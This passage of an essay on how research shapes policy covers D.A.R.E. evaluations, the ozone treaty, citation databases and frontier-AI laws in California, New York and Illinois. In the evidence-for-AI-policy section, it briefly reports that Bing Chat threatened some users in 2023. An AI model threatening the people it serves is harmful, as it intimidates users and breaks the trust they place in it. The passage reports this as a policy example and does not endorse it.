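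Newman and colleagues also found that the division between the political and administrative sides of government complicates the relationship between research and policy. A civil servant who drafts a policy and a minister who has to win an election want different things from research, though the theory treats both as members of one community of "officials". Most of these surveys reached people on the administrative side. An official at the cybersecurity agency might read the study of amateur hackers, check its methods and write a memo recommending thirty days' notice. If the minister has already promised the industry that there will be no new rules, the memo won't affect the policy, but the official can still truthfully report in a survey that they used research.

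## Case histories and citations in policy documents

Investigators can depend less on officials' accounts by reconstructing how a particular policy came about, or by counting references to research in official documents. Case histories can explain why people acted as they did, but there are few of them. Citation counts explain very little, though they cover millions of documents.

### Why school districts kept or dropped D.A.R.E.

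Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983. Police officers visited classrooms, mostly of ten- to twelve-year-olds, to talk about drugs and how to resist pressure from friends. The programme spread quickly after Congress passed a law in 1986 to promote drug education. By 1994 it had reached all fifty states, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government website that now rates it ineffective.

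Berman and Fox (2009), in *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice*, count more than thirty evaluations of D.A.R.E. that found negligible long-term effects on teenagers' drug use. In 1993 the Research Triangle Institute presented early results of a national study paid for by the Justice Department. Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001) reports that D.A.R.E. attacked the study in public and lobbied the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, to suppress it. The agency declined to endorse the report, but cited peer reviews as its reason. In 1998 Dennis Rosenbaum of the University of Illinois at Chicago published a six-year study of 1,798 pupils, which found that the programme's benefits wore off within a year or two and that it was associated with slightly more drug use among suburban pupils.

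Most school districts kept using D.A.R.E. despite the evaluations. Carol Weiss suspected that nobody there was paying attention to the evaluations, so she and her team at Harvard, including Erin Murphy-Graham and Sarah Birkeland, set out to check. They chose sixteen districts in Colorado, Illinois, Kentucky and Massachusetts, eight of which were using D.A.R.E. when the study began in 2001.

Her suspicion was wrong, as she told the Center for Court Innovation in *Carol Weiss, Professor of Educational Policy Emerita at Harvard Graduate School* (2008). Few local officials had read an evaluation, but almost all had seen or read something about the negative findings. Some had cut out newspaper stories, which they showed to the interviewers. Awareness may have been lower elsewhere, because the team had picked states with large evaluations of their own, where officials were more likely to have heard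 the results.

Six of the districts had dropped the programme in the few years before the study, and research played a part each time. Berman and Fox describe three of these cases, using the pseudonyms that Weiss's team gave the districts. In Gardner, Illinois, the health coordinator read a critical magazine article that her husband had saved for her, and the district ended the programme in 1998. This is close to instrumental use, although the coordinator learned of the finding through the sort of channel that Weiss associated with enlightenment.

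In Marlboro, Kentucky, the city manager and a police lieutenant already thought D.A.R.E. was ineffective, and newspaper stories confirmed their opinion. Donald Pelz, whom Alkin and King (2016) quote in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, would have called this conceptual use while the evidence only strengthened their own belief, and symbolic use once they used it to justify their decision about D.A.R.E. to someone else. They could have used it both ways on the same day.

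In Orchard Grove, Massachusetts, a persistent local critic used the evaluations to persuade the town's governing board to end the programme, against the wishes of the school superintendent. The critic probably wanted evidence for a view they already held. The board members may still have changed their minds because of that evidence, so symbolic use by one person can lead to instrumental use by another.

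The districts that kept D.A.R.E. mostly had reasons too, which Weiss described as a mixture of "rationality and rationalization". A school board member in Massachusetts thought it "silly" to expect the programme to reduce drug use by itself. Others valued the contact between police and schools. After the shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado, D.A.R.E. officers at a nearby school helped reassure students that it was safe to come back. Many officials also believed their own version of the programme was better than the ones researchers had tested.

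Rosenbaum (2007) was not persuaded. He objected that D.A.R.E.'s promoters had sold it exclusively as drug prevention, and he recommended ending it or cutting it back heavily. That is a fair complaint about the promoters, but a district that buys a programme for one purpose can sensibly keep it for another. His data are a stronger argument against the districts, because the improvement in pupils' attitudes to the police was among the benefits that wore off. The evaluations did not settle whether a police chief and a superintendent worked together better because they knew each other.

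The case also suggests that the ratings in Weiss's earlier study are weak evidence of how officials will act. The mental health officials in that study rated research that challenged existing policy as more useful, but school officials who knew about such research often kept the policy.

### Imposed use

Some districts that would have kept D.A.R.E. dropped it because of money. New rules for federal drug-prevention grants, which the U.S. Department of Education's *Safe and Drug-Free Schools Program* (1998) calls the "Principles of Effectiveness", took effect on 1 July 1998. Rosenbaum pointed out that districts would for the first time have to provide evidence that their programmes worked in order to get the money. D.A.R.E. was also not on the list of "effective" and "promising" programmes that the government drew up, in preliminary form in 1998 and then as part of a law in 2002.

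Many local officials read the law as forbidding districts to use D.A.R.E., though it did not. According to Patton (2008), in *Intended Uses of Findings*, administrators in some districts felt forced to drop the programme despite local support. Weiss, Murphy-Graham and Birkeland called this "imposed use" in their 2005 article on the case.

Suppose a superintendent has read about the evaluations of D.A.R.E. and still thinks friendly relations with the police are worth an hour a week. She drops the programme because she is afraid of losing the grant. Her decision is consistent with the evidence, but she hasn't changed her mind about the programme. If asked in a survey whether research had determined her choice, she could truthfully say yes.

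Imposed use can therefore work much faster than enlightenment, since nobody has to persuade each district. The federal government still had to be convinced. By the late 1990s, D.A.R.E.'s representatives found that congressmen met them at the door with printouts of negative studies, and in 1998 a House subcommittee called on the organisation to revise its curriculum. The broader idea that schools should choose programmes by their measured effects may have spread among federal officials for years before it became a rule, in which case enlightenment led to the imposed use.

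It is hard to say how much the rule achieved. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Weiss told the class that many districts in her study had cut back or ended D.A.R.E. about eight years after the first negative evidence. She thought enlightenment had finally become a paradigm shift, but she also mentioned that teenage drug use no longer seemed the crisis it had been in the early 1980s. The six districts dropped the programme at roughly the time when Rosenbaum's results, a wave of bad publicity and the federal rule all arrived. Seattle's police chief had decided to drop it in 1996, so some places needed no federal pressure. A comparison with districts that took no federal drug-prevention money would help separate the rule's effect from the other explanations.

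It is also unclear how far D.A.R.E. declined. Petrosino, Birkeland and colleagues (2006), in *US state government and DARE*, interviewed thirty people about the states' role and divided the history into expansion, resilience and decline. Yet when Berman and Fox wrote three years later, D.A.R.E. still claimed on its website to be in about 75 percent of school districts. That figure might include districts with one officer in one school. Weiss's sample can't show how far the programme declined, because she chose half the districts for not using it.

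The value of imposed use also depends on the quality of the approved list. Weiss, Murphy‐Graham and colleagues (2008), in *The Fairy Godmother—and Her Warts*, concluded that the federal requirement had reduced support for a programme that didn't work, but that the evidence for some of the approved alternatives was limited or questionable. The procedure for choosing them appeared biased, and it discounted the judgment of local teachers. They still thought it worthwhile to give evaluations more force. A mistake in a magazine might affect only Gardner, but a mistake on a national list reaches thousands of districts at once. Patton calls it "overuse" when officials treat weak results as definitive.

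The pressure also changed D.A.R.E. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, committed $14 million in 1999 to redesign and test the curriculum. In 2007 D.A.R.E. adopted "keepin' it REAL", a middle-school course listed in a federal registry of evidence-based programmes. D.A.R.E. had spent the 1990s attacking evaluators, but it later commissioned a study of the version for younger children, summarised in D.A.R.E. America's *An Evaluation of the “D.A.R.E.: keepin’ it REAL” Elementary School Program* (2022).

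### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The research on D.A.R.E. was plentiful and consistent. The history of the ozone layer includes a single startling observation, and people who have studied that history closely disagree about the observation's effect.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could drift up to the stratosphere. There, sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss when the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

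In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Other researchers soon confirmed this "ozone hole" with satellite data. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

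These dates make the discovery of the hole look decisive. Governments took eleven years after the theory to agree on a convention, which contained no binding cuts, but they agreed on cuts twenty-eight months after the discovery.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagreed. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), he argued that the hole had little influence on the talks because scientists could not yet explain it. The computer models that the negotiators relied on had not predicted it. Some scientists suspected chlorine, but others thought unusual winds or the solar cycle might be responsible. The expedition that firmly linked the hole to chlorine announced its first results two weeks after the signing.

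The political scientist Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that although the negotiators had formally set the ozone hole aside, it mattered because it changed how they framed the problem. The models had predicted a gradual loss over many decades, so a cautious government could wait and watch. After the discovery, it was much harder to assume that any damage would be slow and predictable, so acting before the science was complete seemed more reasonable.

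These two accounts are more compatible than they look, because Benedick mostly denied instrumental use, while Litfin's claim is about conceptual use. Benedick was well placed to deny instrumental use, since he knew which evidence the delegations had argued about. A negotiator is a less reliable witness to conceptual use, because he can't easily tell why an argument for precaution that had failed in 1984 sounded sensible in 1987. Benedick also had some reason to credit the diplomats.

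Litfin's explanation, though, is hard to refute, like the enlightenment model. One could check whether delegations that had opposed cuts began to talk about sudden or irreversible damage only after May 1985, but one would also have to allow for other changes, such as American CFC producers' growing interest in international rules that would also bind their competitors.

If Litfin is right, a single finding reframed the problem for officials within about two years, much faster than knowledge creep would have. But those officials had been hearing about CFCs for a decade, and several countries had already banned CFC spray cans. The same finding might only have puzzled meteorologists in 1970, before anyone had a theory to connect it with.

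The ozone hole became easier to use as evidence for policy once scientists had explained it. In 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to phase out the main CFCs. Their decision looks more like instrumental use of research, although by then industry had also made progress on substitutes.

### References in 17.5 million documents

A researcher can spend years reconstructing the history of one treaty. Citation databases let researchers examine millions of documents, but only their references. The largest is Overton, which launched in 2019 and collects documents written mainly for or by policymakers.

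*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains how Overton links policy documents to the research they cite. Overton's software scans the full text of a document for anything that looks like a reference and extracts details such as the title and year. It then searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for a match. Each publication there has a DOI, a permanent identifying code, which lets the database connect the policy document to a specific paper.

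By June 2025 the database held about 17.5 million documents, and 7.7 percent of them cited at least one scholarly work. The share varied greatly by publisher.

| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share that cite research |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Others, mainly document repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% |

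Research can strongly influence a government even when few of its documents cite any, so the 4.7 percent doesn't show that governments ignore research. If a ministry publishes one report with two hundred references and ninety-nine short notices with none, only 1 percent of its documents cite research, even if the report shaped everything the ministry did that year.

The overall share of policy documents that cite research also depends on what Overton collects. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) used a June 2020 version of the database, which held 2.73 million documents. About 14.5 percent of them cited research, nearly twice the later share. Although the share fell in the five years between the two versions, the number of documents that cited research rose from roughly 400,000 to about 1.35 million. Murat and colleagues suggest that the share fell partly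 because Overton added many government documents. They leave open whether governments have also come to cite less research.

Fang and colleagues examined 18.3 million papers published between 2010 and 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of them. The share was higher for older papers.

| Year of publication | Approximate age in June 2020 | Share cited in a policy document |
|---|---|---|
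| 2010 | 10 years | 6.5% |
| 2013 | 7 years | 5.5% |
| 2015 | 5 years | 4.2% |
| 2017 | 3 years | 2.7% |
| 2019 | 1 year | 0.8% |

If the papers from 2015 follow the same path as those from 2010, more than a third of the ones that policy documents cite within ten years will get their first such citation after the fifth year. This is roughly in line with Weiss's estimate of five to ten years, but she was estimating how long officials take to respond to the evidence, and a policy document can cite a paper without anybody responding to it.

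A paper's subject affects its chance of being cited in policy even more than its age does. Policy documents had cited 12.3 percent of papers in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.9 percent in mathematics and computer science. Researchers who count policy citations to AI papers should therefore compare those papers with others in computer science before concluding that governments have neglected AI research.

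### Gaps in the record

Murat and colleagues also show that the database's coverage is uneven. It contains relatively few documents from before 2009, so it is of little use for studying the period in which Weiss and Caplan did their interviews. The United States accounts for 40 percent of the documents, while Asia, Africa and Latin America are heavily underrepresented relative to their share of the world's governments. English-language documents make up 67 percent of the total and contain 83 percent of the references to research.

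Some of that difference comes from the software. Overton works best with Western reference styles and has trouble matching papers without a DOI, which are more common in local journals. Japan supplies more documents than almost any other country, but the database finds few references in them. A Japanese city that relies on a Japanese study of flood barriers may appear to have used no research. Overton also errs toward missing references rather than recording false ones, so its counts are probably too low even for documents in English.

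The same problem could affect AI policy documents, because developers publish many of their test results only on their own websites. A government report could discuss such a test for ten pages without adding to the count of scholarly references.

Better software could fix most of these gaps, but it could not detect the influence of research that a policy document doesn't cite. Murat and colleagues mention that officials may consult scientific evidence and leave it out of the final text. Knowledge creep also leaves no reference, so Overton would not list the hypothetical health ministry as a user of the study of amateur hackers.

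A citation count would be a poor record of research use in both the D.A.R.E. and ozone cases. In the D.A.R.E. case, the coordinator in Gardner read a magazine, and few of the other local officials had read an evaluation they could have cited. The Montreal Protocol is among the best-known examples of science influencing policy, but as a treaty it has no reference list. According to Murat and colleagues, documents on law and politics generally cite less research than those on health or the economy. A count may therefore miss the influence of research in the areas where binding decisions are made.

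Institutions include the references they want readers to see, and these can be symbolic as well as honest acknowledgements. A document may also cite a study to dismiss it, as D.A.R.E.'s defenders would have had to do with Rosenbaum's. The database counts each of these citations as one reference.

References between policy documents can reveal some of the indirect influence. About 10.6 percent of the documents in Overton cite another policy document. If a health ministry cites a report by an international agency, and that report cites the study of amateur hackers, an investigator can follow the chain back to the study. The investigator can't do this if somebody along the way passed on the idea in conversation instead of citing it.

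### Cases chosen after the outcome

Case histories can record influences such as conversations, saved magazine articles and fears about grants. Their main weakness is that researchers usually choose cases because something interesting has already happened. People write books about the ozone hole because a treaty followed. If ten equally alarming discoveries had led to no treaty, few people would have written about them, and the ozone case would make such discoveries look far more influential than they are.

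An article from the Global Family Research Project credits another study, a 1960s evaluation of the High/Scope preschool in Ypsilanti, Michigan, with completely changing how Americans think about early childhood education and laying the foundation for the movement towards universal preschool. The article reasonably points out that an investigator who only checked whether Michigan's policymakers acted on the evaluation would have missed these effects. But nobody could have picked out this evaluation in advance, and to generalise from it, one would need to know how many other preschool studies of that decade had no influence.

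Choosing cases by outcome is less of a problem if the investigator includes both outcomes, as Weiss did when she visited eight districts with D.A.R.E. and eight without it. She found that officials in both groups knew about the evaluations, so ignorance could not explain the difference. A study of only the districts that had dropped the programme would probably have concluded that bad publicity was enough to end it.

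Another method starts with the research and follows it forward, whether or not it has any effect. Patton and his students did this in the 1970s with twenty evaluations of federal health programmes. Seventy-eight percent of the decision makers who answered said the evaluation had affected the programme, as did 90 percent of the evaluators. But none of the twenty had led directly and immediately to a major decision. In the most dramatic case, an administrator ended a pilot programme after a negative evaluation, which he said had carried "about a third of the weight" in the decision.

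These were evaluations of particular programmes, written for the people who ran them, so they were more likely than most research to be used directly. Twenty is also too few to rule out the rare study that changes a major policy. To estimate how often a startling discovery changes policy, a researcher would have to list such discoveries as they appeared, before anyone knew which ones would lead to a treaty, and then wait to see which ones did.

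## How AI risk research entered reports and laws, 2023 to 2026

Investigators can trace the effects of AI risk research on policy as they appear. Since 2023, experts have written reports for governments on the dangers of frontier models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about them. The reports and bills are public and dated, so anyone can compare their wording and see which came first. Legislators adopted some ideas within months of a report, but dropped much of what researchers had recommended about outside checks on AI companies.

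### The evidence dilemma

In November 2023, governments at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI and its risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second with guidance from over 100 experts, including some nominated by more than 30 countries. The series makes no policy recommendations.

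The 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may mean acting too late, especially if AI capabilities jump suddenly. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

The phrase soon appeared in a California report. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to prepare the report. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) quoted the dilemma at length and argued from it that if evidence is scarce, governments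 can adopt rules that produce more of it.

This is conceptual use, because it turns the lack of evidence from a reason to wait into a problem that policy can work on. At first, only researchers used the concept. In September 2025, legislative staff quoted it in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's next bill on frontier models.

The phrase took less than eight months to get from the first edition to the committee, whereas Weiss estimated that knowledge creep takes five to ten years. It moved among people who were already connected. Bommasani helped write both editions of the international report, and Bengio reviewed a draft of the California one. This is the kind of issue network that Weiss described.

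It is less clear whether the phrase changed any official's mind. Newsom had already described both sides of the dilemma in his veto message, four months before the first edition. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that rules must rest on empirical evidence. The report may have given him and others a better name for something they already believed.

### What California took from its own report

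Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 as its successor. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, he said in February 2025 that he was "closely monitoring" the governor's working group. The bill was modest at that stage. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster.

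The California Senate passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues, who had released a draft of their report in March, published the final version on 17 June. The Assembly then amended the bill to require large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models (California Legislature, *SB 53*, floor analysis, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026.

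This order of events fits the committee staff's statement that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". But a recommendation can match a law without having caused it, and some of these ideas were older than the report.

| What the California report recommended | What SB 53 does | Link between them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Similar, but SB 1047 had already proposed public safety protocols |
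| Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers must report within 15 days, and the public may report too | Probably instrumental use |
| Independent outsiders should assess models | Developers must disclose how far they used outsiders, but need not use any | Mostly dropped |
| Whistleblower protection could cover dangers that break no law | Protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger | Similar, but an early version of the bill already covered dangers |
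| Thresholds based on a developer's size are generally undesirable | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The law goes against the report |
| Thresholds should be easy to update | A state department recommends changes every year | Followed in a weak form |

Incident reporting is the best candidate for instrumental use. The committee staff quoted Bommasani and colleagues' proposal to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and wrote that the amendments incorporated it. But SB 1047 would also have required developers to report safety incidents, so the new part is mainly the channel for the public. Under Landry and colleagues' strict definition, this would count as instrumental use only if legislators would otherwise have left that channel out.

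The opening of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), where legislators explain their reasons, follows the report much more closely than the law's requirements do. It credits the working group with "sound principles" and copies one of them almost word for word. In another principle, Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The law repeats this sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations. It also drops the reference to a "trust-but-verify approach" from a third principle.

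Legislators had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, one of several changes that committee staff attributed to opponents' concerns. The edited sentences are consistent with that political compromise. A program comparing the two texts would find them nearly identical, although the law had lost most of its verification requirements. This part of the law uses the research mostly symbolically, since it imposes no duties and lends the bill the authority of the governor's own experts.

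Research on the risks themselves had a clearer effect. Citing the international report, Bommasani and colleagues listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. The law names the same three as possible catastrophic risks, but leaves out the judgement about the strength of the evidence and another item on the list, large-scale effects on jobs. This looks like conceptual use and resembles the selective borrowing Wingens found in German documents. The report probably didn't introduce these dangers to Californian legislators, because SB 1047 had already aimed to prevent catastrophic harm.

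Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both quoted the working group's report. Anthropic, an AI developer, wrote that the bill implemented the group's principle of "trust but verify", although the bill no longer required audits by then. Three business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, accurately quoted the report's warning about thresholds based on a developer's size. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026) identified OpenAI as the only publicly known company subject to the law's heaviest duties.

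Journalists changed the report's meaning as well. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* said that the panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. In fact, Bommasani and colleagues had written that broader coverage might improve accountability but would also cost more. Readers would have thought the law departed from the report more than it did.

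Politics explains the governor's change of position better than the report does. One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 also covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and it reserves most of its duties for rich companies. If that objection had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. But SB 53 requires much less of developers, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30 percent for repeat offences. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes SB 1047 as the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists.

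The report could still have mattered by giving the governor and the senator proposals they could both accept, much like the commissions Weiss described.

### How New York and Illinois followed

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, the same month the California working group finished its final report, so the report had little chance to influence the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely tracks California's SB 53 in many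 respects.

New York's law therefore resembles the California report mostly in wording. New York's negotiators could borrow from SB 53 without reading the research behind it. They also had a practical reason to borrow, since companies can comply more easily with two similar laws than with two different ones. An investigator who counted the same provisions in both states as two cases of research use would probably be counting one case twice.

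Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as modelled in significant part on California's and New York's. From 2028, the Illinois law also requires large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither of the other two laws has this requirement.

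The Illinois audit provision resembles the California report's argument for outside assessment, but without drafts or letters that connect them, we can't say that the report led to the provision. The report mentioned that Illinois was considering a bill with annual third-party audits, so the idea was circulating there before the report was finished. SB 1047 had also included audits.

California returned to outside assessment in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system for independent organisations to assess AI models. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says in his office's statement *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it codifies "one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel. This may be instrumental use of the panel's work after a fifteen-month delay. But McNerney also had good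 reason to cite the governor's own panel, and in the same statement he mentioned alarming news about AI from that week.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Newsom's veto was part of a wider argument about how much governments must know before they regulate AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote several people who wanted to wait. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others told Newsom there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

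This case deserves to be taken seriously, because a government that has no idea how likely a harm is can't easily judge whether preventing it is worth the cost. An early rule may also write a mistake into law. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing. Bommasani and colleagues cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example. A threshold that covers the most dangerous models this year may miss some of the most dangerous models three years from now.

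Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased towards certain problems. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure or have not happened yet leave even less evidence. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes helped engineers dismiss warnings.

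They also argue that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations that call for more evidence and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, Lofgren's letter about AI, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with an AI system, while process rules govern how the developer works. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because making companies test, document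 and report would supply the missing evidence.

Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide's warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court. They list fifteen process measures, from registering models to protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the United States and the United Kingdom had fully adopted only one of them, a government AI institute.

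The comparison with tobacco is the weaker part of their argument. It shows that an industry can abuse calls for evidence, but not that everyone who calls for evidence is wrong. The same call for more evidence could be misleading about cigarettes and reasonable about AI, because the US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas the evidence on AI catastrophes was much thinner in 2024.

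The argument for process rules is stronger, because it doesn't require AI to be dangerous. If the reports show little risk, governments will have learned something useful at a modest price. But Casper and colleagues are too optimistic when they call the downside of such rules "practically negligible". Bommasani and colleagues, who favour incident reporting, mention that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They also cite an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. A government that collects reports without hiring people to read them will learn little from them.

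Casper and colleagues aimed some of their criticism at Rishi Bommasani, the Stanford researcher who later became a lead writer of the California report. In a 2024 article, he and sixteen co-authors wrote that before governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues thought the article's milestones were so vague that others could use them to stall.

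By June 2025 the two sides held similar positions. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also used the history of tobacco as a warning about companies that hide what they know. They counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, noting that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. They wanted research to guide rules that would in turn make companies disclose what researchers need. Both sides support disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

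The two groups still differ over marginal risk, the danger a model adds. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to centre their decisions on it, while Casper and colleagues expect any forecast of it to be partly speculative. They also differ in how far they trust the existing evidence. These disagreements matter little for a reporting rule but would matter for a ban, because a government deciding whether to stop a model's release would have to say how large that risk is. Casper and colleagues give it less help with that than with reporting requirements.

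### Researchers, officials and companies

People who study AI risk often also make policy about it, or work with those who do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employs AI researchers to test models, and its staff help run the secretariat of the international report. Institutes like it may be a weak test of Wingens's prediction about researchers who join a ministry, because their main work is research and they may change newcomers less than a finance ministry would.

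In California, the committee staff cited technical papers and system cards, the documents in which companies describe tests of a new model. The staff also described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.

The analysis does contain mistakes that a specialist would have caught. At one point it gives SB 1047's computing threshold in operations per second, though the threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed. It also states that chatbots make up half of all internet activity, citing an article about bots, a category that includes search-engine crawlers and many other automated programs. So the communication version of the two-communities theory still applies, though much less than it did in the 1970s.

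The wider gap is between AI companies and everyone else. When Bommasani and colleagues updated the California report's account of the risks in 2025, they relied heavily on what companies published about their own models. OpenAI reported in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Legislators then cited the report as a reason to regulate the same companies.

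Officials have trouble interpreting such a warning. A company that admits a danger may be acting against its own interest, which makes the admission more credible. But it may also be advertising how powerful its model is, or encouraging rules that smaller rivals would find hard to meet. Officials have even less reason to trust a company's report that it found no danger.

Independent researchers could check, but they often lack the access to do so. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored fourteen large developers on transparency. The developers averaged 31 percent for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for transparency about their models' effects after release. Companies' terms of service often forbid the testing that safety researchers do, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing her account or being sued. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates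 signed a letter asking for legal protection.

Government institutes may get better access, but if it depends on a company's consent, they have to stay on good terms with the company they are testing. The two-communities theory describes a similar conflict between researchers and agencies. Compulsory outside audits would reduce this dependence, so their removal from SB 53 matters more than it might seem. California relies instead on a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

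Universities are not fully independent either. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company affiliations that it didn't disclose. They included Fei-Fei Li, who went on to co-lead the California working group, and Percy Liang, one of its senior advisers. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These ties don't make the California report wrong, and its support for outside evaluation hardly favoured the industry. But officials have fewer disinterested experts on frontier AI to choose from than there are professors in the field.

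### Findings that expire

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. Humans could solve all of the environments, but frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

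Suppose an official at the hypothetical health ministry read about the first result in March 2026 and concluded that AI systems can't cope with anything unfamiliar, so an AI-run attack would fail on a hospital network with an unusual design. Her conclusion went further than the test did, as usually happens when ideas creep into policy. If it took five years to become common sense in the ministry, the low end of Weiss's estimate, her colleagues would all believe it by March 2031. By then, the result behind it would have been out of date for 52 months, since November 2026.

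Evidence about what AI systems can't do may also never stay consistent long enough for the gradual influence on policy that Weiss described to begin. Officials may then rely on an outdated idea that was well founded when they first heard it, which is an unusual route to endarkenment.

Findings about what AI systems can do stay true longer. If a model can help amateurs find software flaws, later models can probably do it too, and do it better. But the finding may still become less useful for a particular decision. For example, a rule that restricts one dangerous model achieves little once ten others have the same ability.

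Concepts depend less on any one result. Between the two editions of the international report, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a person's work to about half an hour, but the concept of the evidence dilemma hardly changed. Its vagueness probably helps it last, since people who want to regulate now and people who want to wait can both accept it. That vagueness also makes it less useful to an official who has to choose between regulating and waiting.

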